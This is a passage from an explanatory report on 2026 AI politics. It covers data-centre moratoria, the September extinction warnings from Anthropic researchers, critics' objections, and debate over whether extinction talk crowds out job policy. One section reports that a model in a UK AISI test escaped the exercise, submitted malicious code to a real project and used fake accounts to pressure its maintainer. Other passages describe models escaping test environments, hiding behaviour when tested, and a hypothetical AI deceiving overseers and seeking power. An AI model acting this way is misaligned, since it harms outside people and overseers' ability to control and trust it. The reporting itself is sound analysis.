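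If people object mainly to higher bills, a law that makes AI companies pay for their own power could win many of them over and reduce support for a halt. If Krueger is right, cheaper electricity would change little, and stopping construction wouldn't satisfy people for long either. He considers a moratorium on data centres insufficient and would rather control the chips.

### Unions on both sides

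Trade unions disagree about data centres, as Jacobin described in August in *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. Electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and others in the building trades gain work from every new site, while white-collar workers fear that the AI running there will take their jobs.

An electrician on a half-built site would lose work as soon as construction halted. An insurance clerk would gain only if scarcer compute made AI too expensive for the clerk's employer, which might take years or never happen. The building trades therefore have the more immediate stake, and their unions would have good reason to fight hard over it.

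Opponents of data centres often argue that few people work in one after it opens. This is a good argument to make to a town council, but it matters little to electricians who move from site to site and need a new project when the last one ends. The union jobs promised in the Sanders bill would not help them until the halt was over.

### After the election

A state moratorium is most likely to come first in Maine. Its legislature passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centres above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Pingree, her successor, has said she would sign a ban, and Democrats have enlarged their majorities in the legislature. In Texas, Hinojosa will have a Democratic House but a Republican Senate, so a law to stop construction would need some Republican votes.

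Ohio's campaigners want to write the 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution. They missed the deadline to submit the 413,487 signatures needed for the 2026 ballot and now aim for November 2027. They succeeded at the polls this November, but the high turnout raised the number of signatures they will need. Ohio requires signatures equal to ten per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reported that turnout was a record. A Massachusetts proposal, which could not reach the ballot until November 2028, would require two-thirds of local voters to approve a data centre before it could get a permit.

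Some Democrats in Washington took the results as a reason to look beyond data-centre construction to AI itself. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the new Congress to start with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised investigations and joked that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Food & Water Watch has also widened its focus. Ten days after the vote, it published *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), which cites threats to the economy, democracy and the planet.

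Turner Lee and West (2026), in *How the 2026 midterms could reshape data center policy*, expect the results to change policy on data centres and perhaps on the wider technology industry. Investors have started to allow for such changes. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost". She forecast longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays for an industry already struggling with power, permits and finance, as quoted by Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. She did not predict a halt, and noted that efforts before the election to slow construction had either been temporary or "struggled to advance".

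## The September 2026 extinction warnings and the claim that the risk is negligible

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the votes on data centres, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and joined Anthropic only in July, according to TechSpot (2026). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day the posts had more than 110 million views.

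The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon considered the two companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure it operates under. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. Fortune (2026) criticised him for giving few specifics and noted that he mainly appealed to other researchers, urging them to demand different conditions.

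Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. Alignment means getting an AI system to act reliably as its developers intend, including within the limits they set. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported. He worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself enough to become an existential threat.

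Many retellings changed the warning's meaning by leaving out the word "low". Hubinger's estimate is about machines that do not exist yet, so finding today's chatbots unthreatening is not a reason to reject it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) likewise stressed that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat. The same article quoted a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

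Employees of AI companies had raised such fears before. In July, after reports that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter urging Washington to back ways of "deliberately pacing" the technology. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety since 2023. This time, unlike before, a senior researcher who still worked at the company publicly agreed and gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

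### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people assumed that Anthropic was advertising. The journalist Kat Tenbarge called apocalyptic claims a proven way for the industry to build "market hype" and influence regulation (Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*). The science writer Philip Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed the story of humanity's destruction (Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*).

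Coxon is a poor example of this. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Hubinger can't offer the same defence, because he made his estimate as an employee, shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. It isn't clear whether that interest would favour a higher or a lower estimate, since a forecast of extinction might impress some investors and frighten off others.

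Even the scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of such forecasts, accepts that at least some of these companies believe them. He thinks Coxon was well placed to describe what his colleagues believe. Their belief does not make the forecasts right, and Marcus sees less reason to trust them on how the world works outside their technical field. If the charge of marketing were true, it would be a reason to give the warnings less weight as testimony, but it would not refute the argument behind them.

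### The argument for a high estimate

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Hubinger and Coxon are mostly concerned with loss of control, and their argument has three steps.

**AI becomes much more capable than people.** In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement.

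There is some evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun in a weak form. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in a year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Taken at face value, this means the company would have made about 1.2 years' progress in that year without AI, rather than two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. A faster pace is also not enough for an explosion, which would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner even as the remaining problems got harder.

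**Developers cannot reliably set a model's goals.** They train it by rewarding outputs that score well and adjusting its internal numbers accordingly, rather than by writing goals into it directly. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score may therefore behave identically while someone is checking, and behave differently only in situations that training did not cover. A system more capable than its developers will meet many such situations.

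SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that Coxon expects systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Such a system could copy itself to other computers, deceive its overseers or pay people to do physical work. It would not need to hate people to act against them, because money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, and people who might switch it off are an obstacle.

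Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon resigned. He expects that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, people will "permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". The death of most people is not extinction, so the argument for extinction needs a fourth step, from loss of control to the death of everyone.

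The four steps multiply:

P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(wrong goals) × P(it takes control) × P(everyone dies)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone gives them 60, 50, 60 and 60 per cent. These are invented figures, but they show how a person can reach an estimate like Hubinger's without being sure of anything:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.11

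A second person who agrees about the first three steps but gives the last only 1 per cent gets 0.0018, or about one in 550. Both people expect superhuman AI, and both think it has a 30 per cent chance of existing with the wrong goals. One doubt at the end makes their totals differ by a factor of sixty. Most of the serious objections work in this way, by attacking one step. (Deliberate misuse would add to the total, because it is a separate route.)

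### No known way to kill everyone

Marcus (2026) disputes the last step of the extinction argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written two days after Coxon's posts, he grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he does not believe that they are trying to take over or will be soon. Even if they were superintelligent and wanted power, he argues, somebody would still have to explain how that leads to the "complete annihilation" of the species, and he says he has never seen anyone do so with nuance and sophistication.

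The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He finds it weakest where it describes how AI would wipe out humanity. He thinks such writers underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting a war between people and machines.

The difficulty of killing everyone strengthens the objection. About eight billion people are spread across every continent and thousands of islands, some of them hardly connected to the internet. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave 800,000 survivors. People would also fight back by using armies, cutting power lines and isolating networks. As long as AI depends on human workers to run power stations and make chips, killing them would destroy the AI too, so it would first need robots that could maintain the whole supply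 chain.

The usual reply is that a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. Similarly, if an AI really is far more capable than people, people's failure to foresee its plan is little comfort. This is a fair answer to the demand for a detailed scenario, but the analogy is limited. Chess has fixed rules, and grandmasters have a long record of beating amateurs. Superhuman AI has no such record, and great skill doesn't guarantee victory when some goals may be physically very hard to achieve.

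A better reply is that extinction might not require hunting down the survivors. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by taking their land. An AI that ran its own industry might cover farmland with power stations or heat the planet, regardless of the effects on people. That would take longer than an attack but be harder to resist, because people would already have lost control.

Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control that people survive. Marcus's argument considerably lowers the probability of extinction, but it has much less effect on the probability that a few hundred million people survive in a world run by machines, which would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

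Marcus does not use his argument to defend the industry either. He told Fox Business in October that AI would cost lives and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The psychologist Steven Pinker also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Someone can therefore believe the risk of extinction is negligible and still want strict rules.

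### Slow adoption and human bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the word even for electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming beings in their own right. People often summarise their case as slow diffusion, meaning that a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation.

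In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made clear in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that this argument is about jobs. An attacker, they wrote, does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI before doing harm. On misuse they rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to download, yet they helped defenders, who had the same tools and better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, AI may supply information, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can restrict access to each.

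The record supports Kapoor and Narayanan on past tools, but defenders benefited because their tools were as good as the attackers'. They expect defenders to keep having comparable tools, since publicly available models are at most months behind the best ones. If a single company's internal system pulled far ahead of everything else and escaped control, hospitals and power companies would have to defend themselves with much weaker AI.

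So their case depends on whether such a leap can happen, and Narayanan took up that question in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work it had automated. Delegating a task to AI, he argued in a note, is not the same as automating the task. Automating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, which in turn does not guarantee faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion (Narayanan). He gives three reasons:

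- Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code. Output has risen moderately, the benefits for users are unclear, and the companies still need engineers.
- Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI may make this worse, because researchers who use the same models tend to get the same ideas.
- People can hand over any task that they understand well enough to specify. What remains is the work between tasks, which is hard to define and still essential, so people remain the bottleneck.

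He welcomes the bottleneck because it lets people supervise the process at many points. He says this argument no longer holds in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successor with no person involved and human control "can break". He would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will invalidate every calculation of what AI can't do. METR's estimate gives this view some support because it concerns measured progress, not just the number of tasks handed over. However, benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of research, and people at Anthropic still choose what to work on.

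A company that wants to move faster has a strong reason to remove the people who slow it down. Narayanan's human bottleneck therefore exists partly because companies choose to keep it, and whether it lasts depends partly on regulation. This makes his position closer to Hubinger's than it sounds. Both think a closed loop could be dangerous, but Narayanan thinks it is further off and easier to prevent.

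Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a government needs more justification to restrict a technology if the restriction responds to harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A construction halt to prevent extinction would meet the first two conditions, but not the third if Congress passed it as an ordinary law.

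### Machines nobody knows how to build

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the first step. He wrote in September that nobody has any idea how to create a superintelligent machine or knows whether one is possible. He thinks enlarging language models won't be nearly enough and many key innovations are missing. He accuses the companies of dodging the problem by saying that their models will solve it themselves.

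That accusation describes the companies' plan accurately, but it doesn't show that the plan will fail. If AI can do a growing share of AI research, the missing innovations may arrive even though no one knows today what they are. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

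Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts the second and third steps. He calls the idea that AI will dominate people "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will build fixed safeguards into future systems. But a system with no wish to dominate may still seek power because power is useful, whatever its final goal. LeCun's second point is a prediction, since nobody has yet built such safeguards into a superhuman system. It could come true, but Hubinger, whose job is to work on this problem, says his company isn't clearly on track to solve it.

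### By 2030, or ever

Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, which is 2030, while Hubinger spoke of the next decade, which runs to 2036. A critic who shows that what they warned of will not happen by 2030 has therefore answered Coxon but not Hubinger.

Several of the objections are only about timing, including Marcus's remark that machines are not yet superintelligent, Newport's claim that many innovations are missing, and the point about the speed of adoption, since slow adoption postpones an effect without preventing it. These are good reasons to doubt predictions for 2030 but are much less reassuring about 2050, and a person could accept all of them and still want safety research to start now.

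Other objections, if they are right, apply at any date. Marcus doubts that anything could kill everyone, LeCun holds that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, and Newport suspects that superintelligence may be impossible. Narayanan's bottleneck could also last indefinitely, but only while people stay in the loop.

The timing objections have weakened since September. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November, after the METR report, Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is one expert's forecast, and the article notes that there are many sceptics. But a critic who relies on timing now has to defend a claim about the next few years, whereas a year ago it was easier to assume that there was plenty of time.

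### Why the estimates don't compare

The table lists eight estimates. Those from Hinton and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, come from Axios. Those from Bengio and LeCun come from JLW Newsletter (2026), a minor publication that repeats older estimates. Fortune (2026) reports the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. "History" marks estimates from before 2025.

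| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Personal judgement, 2026 |
| Christiano | No number, but he "expects" it | Permanent loss of control | None stated | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | Personal judgement, 2026 |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | Personal judgement, 2025 |
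| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | Personal judgement, history |
| Bengio | About 20% | "Doom" | None stated | None stated | Personal judgement, history |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | Personal judgement, history |
| AI Impacts survey, general question | 5% | Extinction or something similarly severe | None stated | None stated | Typical answer, history |
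| AI Impacts survey, question about control | 10% | The same, through loss of control | None stated | None stated | Typical answer, history |

The people in the table were estimating different things, so averaging their numbers would be misleading. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a dictatorship or a war that most people survive. Marcus could accept a 25 per cent chance of things going that badly and still put the chance of extinction close to zero.

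The missing periods matter just as much. Suppose the risk is the same in every decade, at 10 per cent. Over three decades it comes to

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27,

or 27 per cent, well above Hinton's range if he meant his figure to cover all time.

The same p(doom) can also reflect very different beliefs about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One person thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of arriving this decade and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. Another gives it only a 10 per cent chance of arriving but is certain that it would be fatal. Both have a p(doom) of 10 per cent. The first might want more money for safety research, since they think superintelligence probably wouldn't kill everyone, while the second would see no use in anything except a ban.

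None of these numbers is based on past cases, because there are none. Axios observes that inside an AI company 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas a passenger who heard the same figure before a flight would get off the plane. In the survey, the typical answer for loss of control was twice as high as for an AI disaster of any kind, which is inconsistent because loss of control is one way AI could cause a disaster. Either the wording changed people's answers or different people answered the two questions, so a difference of five percentage points in such a survey means little.

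Hinton's lower figure is a thousand times LeCun's upper limit, a gap too large for differences in wording to explain. Both men helped to invent the technology. Asking more experts would not settle which of them is right, because they disagree about the steps in the argument. Evidence of how AI systems behave is more useful for judging those steps than another estimate. How small a probability would have to be before a government could ignore it is a separate calculation.

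### A model that attacked a real software project

On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving their systems. They had given AI agents a hacking exercise in which the agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to its developer, Anthropic (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

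In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a program's users by corrupting something the program depends on. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of finding it.

The conditions made bad behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. It had also set up the task wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more extreme methods (Cyber Daily). The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they assumed that models with alignment training did not need that instruction.

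Mythos 5 had reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation in a simulation to test whether the attack was an honest mistake. The model again often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies produced similar results.

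These findings are good evidence for the second step of the argument, that developers cannot yet set goals reliably. Anthropic had trained the model not to behave like this, and the model could state the relevant fact about harm when asked. The findings are also some evidence about means, because the model could open accounts and send code to a stranger without any company first reorganising its work. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that attacks do not depend on adoption.

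They are not evidence that a model wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. Mythos 5 was trying to finish its assigned task by means nobody had approved. It failed, and ordinary security staff stopped it. A clumsy attack on one project is very far from defeating every government, and the incident does not answer Marcus's question about the last step. It fits well with Hubinger's judgement that current models are low-risk but that the method for controlling stronger ones is missing.

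Serious cases also seem to be rare. After learning that Claude models had broken into outside systems during other tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases. It found four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In those four, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The size of the search is reassuring, but Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

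Newer Claude models did better when AISI repeated the July scenario. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training might explain it, or the newer models might more often recognise that they are being tested. If training is the reason, developers are making progress on the second step. But if the models are recognising the tests, their good results are weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere, and developers will find it harder to tell whether the next model is safe.

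## The argument that extinction talk crowds out concern about jobs

Even an accurate warning about extinction could do harm by taking attention from other problems. Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor, made this case to Mills on 2 November, the day before the midterms. He thinks people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but says the focus on it "is stealing all the attention" from many things that are "already going to happen". His main example is jobs. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help their staff do more (augmentation) rather than to replace them (automation). If the panic settles on "it's going to kill us all", he says, nobody will be able to talk about anything else.

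### Mollick's four premises

His argument has four premises:

1. Attention is limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up a large share of it.
3. Governments neglect job policy as a result.
4. Job policy is where action would help.

The first is plainly true of a single person or committee, although a country's total attention to AI can grow. The second and third are causal claims that researchers can test. Mollick gives the least support for the fourth. He names no particular law, and he says most chief executives he talks to already know they don't want pure automation, because firing everyone is no way to beat a competitor. He adds that jobs tend to evolve and that not everything is happening immediately. If he is right about the executives and the pace, a policy for augmentation has less to change and more time to do it. He could reply that executives may change their minds once a rival cuts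 its wage bill, and that gradual change is easier to steer from the start.

None of the premises is about how likely extinction is, so Mollick could accept Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade and still object to how much people talk about extinction.

Albergotti made a similar argument in Semafor three days after Jacob Coxon's posts, but he objects to blind belief in the warnings. More scepticism would solve that problem but not Mollick's, since people can spend months arguing about whether AI will kill them while neglecting jobs.

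### Three experiments on worry

The best test of the second premise comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

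The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics. Everyone then rated existential risks, benefits, and immediate harms such as job losses, bias and misinformation.

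If extinction talk distracts people, the first group should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
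|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
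| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment also asked about capability on a ten-point scale and found weaker effects. Five of the six results on immediate harms were increases, but only one of those was statistically clear.

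The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it, so it may well be due to chance. But it is the result closest to Mollick's complaint. Someone who has just read about the end of the world might see losing a job as less serious, even if it seems no less likely.

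Participants saw five headlines once, in early 2024, which is little exposure compared with the coverage in the autumn of 2026. The ratings also combine job losses with other immediate harms, so worry about jobs could have changed differently from the average.

A more basic limit is that the ratings measure how much people worry, whereas Mollick is talking about how they spend their time. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten and still have time to read about only one of them. The first two experiments did ask people to rank the risks, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a suitably modest conclusion.

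### Polls since the experiments

Polls suggest that worries about extinction and job losses have mostly grown together. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 71 per cent of Americans told Pew in June that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent two years earlier. Gallup (2026) also found growing concern about AI eliminating American jobs. Over roughly the same period, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives hardly changed.

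An earlier YouGov poll, by contrast, fits the distraction argument. It found that worry about the end of the human race had risen since March 2025, while the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen. But people may simply have thought jobs in their own industry were safer than jobs in the country as a whole.

None of these polls shows cause and effect. AI became much more capable over the period, which could have increased both fears, and worry about jobs might have risen further if nobody had mentioned extinction.

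Polling from before and after the September warnings allows a rough comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, by the end of that month, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent, little changed from March. Three weeks of alarming news therefore did not make people noticeably less worried about everyday harm, although the question was not specifically about work.

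### Hearings, headlines and grants

Public concern about jobs can stay level while institutions shift time and money to extinction risk. A congressional committee has a limited number of hearing days, a newspaper has one front page, and a foundation cannot spend the same money on research into both AI control and wages. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against the simple claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, but considers the effect of such talk on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

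Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions. They identified four ways in which talk of extinction might distract from present harms:

- It could increase hype and investment.
- It could let technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It could help companies steer public debate towards the future.
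- It could lead politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction was the cause, and whether it drew attention from present harms. They found the argument largely unsupported but allowed that some distraction was possible. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown.

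This is useful evidence against the idea that extinction talk has taken over lawmaking, but much of it concerns deepfakes and bias, not jobs. It also comes from 2023 and 2024. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so at least one of the authors has a stake in the answer.)

Growth in attention to jobs also doesn't show whether extinction talk crowds it out. Suppose a legislature held ten hearings on AI one year, five of them about jobs, and 30 the next year, eight of them about jobs. Attention to jobs has grown, but its share has fallen from a half to about a quarter. Whether extinction talk crowded jobs out depends on how many hearings on jobs the legislature would have held without it. That number could be lower than eight if the extinction warnings were what got legislators interested in AI.

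Extinction talk most clearly crowds out concern about jobs when time is fixed in advance. *Big bang, low bar* describes how discussion of existential risk reached the White House and Downing Street before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Swoboda and his co-authors accept that the summit emphasised that risk, and compare the event to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming rather than habitat loss. That is a reasonable defence of one meeting, but ministers who spend an hour of a summit on extinction cannot spend it on jobs, and job losses cross borders too.

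Bernie Sanders's two bills are a small example of both possibilities. Extinction became more prominent in his programme when the summary of the second bill left out jobs, but the first bill was still before Congress, with its demands about job displacement unchanged.

### Would less talk of extinction help workers?

Mollick's third premise is that extinction talk is the reason governments neglect job policy. They may instead neglect it because AI is a low priority for voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Although 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI off that list. The 6 per cent includes anyone who chose AI because of jobs,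 so the larger problem for job policy may be that AI gets little political attention overall. The poll came before the September warnings, which may have raised the 6 per cent figure.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also asked why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, even though people widely expect it to transform labour markets and earlier technological upheavals often led to political conflict. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The lack of strong polarisation predates Coxon's resignation, so his warnings cannot be the original cause.

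More publicity about jobs might not change much either. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang told different groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon and Zhang concluded that making the threat feel closer may not build support for regulation or a safety net. This suggests that shifting some publicity from extinction to jobs would not automatically produce the policies Mollick wants.

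Campaigners have found that fears about jobs and extinction can work together. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked conservative and liberal focus groups to react to messages moment by moment with a dial. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most convincing story started with current problems such as jobs, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe.

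These results make it unlikely that campaigners are leaving jobs out of their speeches to talk about extinction, since that would make the speeches less effective. But the story in the dial tests was an argument for safety guardrails, not for wage insurance or retraining, so a campaign could talk about jobs constantly without asking politicians for anything that would help people who have lost theirs.

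### Jobs and extinction as one problem

Grace rejects the idea that worries about jobs and extinction compete, because she sees unemployment and extinction as parts of the same loss of power to AI that outcompetes people. She compares choosing between them to asking drivers whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. If she is right, time spent on one problem also goes partly towards the other.

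The strongest objection to Grace is that the two AI problems mostly need different remedies, even if they have the same cause, whereas in the seatbelt comparison the same belt prevents both outcomes. Wage insurance would help an office clerk whose employer switched to AI but do nothing about an AI system with the wrong goals. Better control over an AI system's goals could make the clerk's position worse by giving employers a more reliable replacement.

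Some policies would address both extinction risk and job losses. The superintelligence bill, for example, would ban the AI most likely to make people unemployable. But Mollick is worried about job losses from much weaker systems, and legislators would still have to divide their time between those losses and extinction risk.

### The bubble argument

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project, Scherer thinks that people who warn that AI will take every job or kill everyone flatter the industry, because they have accepted the companies' central claim that AI is about to transform the world. He criticises Sanders in particular for a report warning that AI could replace 97 million jobs, because the main source for that number was ChatGPT.

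Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues that language models produce plausible text without regard to whether it is true, so they are often useless where accuracy matters. In his view, companies that blame AI for layoffs are frequently looking for an excuse. The real danger to jobs is that people have overestimated AI and invested accordingly:

- The eight most valuable American companies are all technology firms with large bets on AI, and they make up nearly 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 share index.
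- He expects big technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025.
- More and more of that money is debt, much of it from lightly regulated private lenders, and many data-centre loans fall due within a few years.

The argument is strongest on the timing of the loans. A data centre has to earn money before its loan falls due, so a crash could follow even if AI transforms the economy, but in ten years instead of three. Workers well outside the technology industry would then lose jobs as companies cut spending and household savings shrank.

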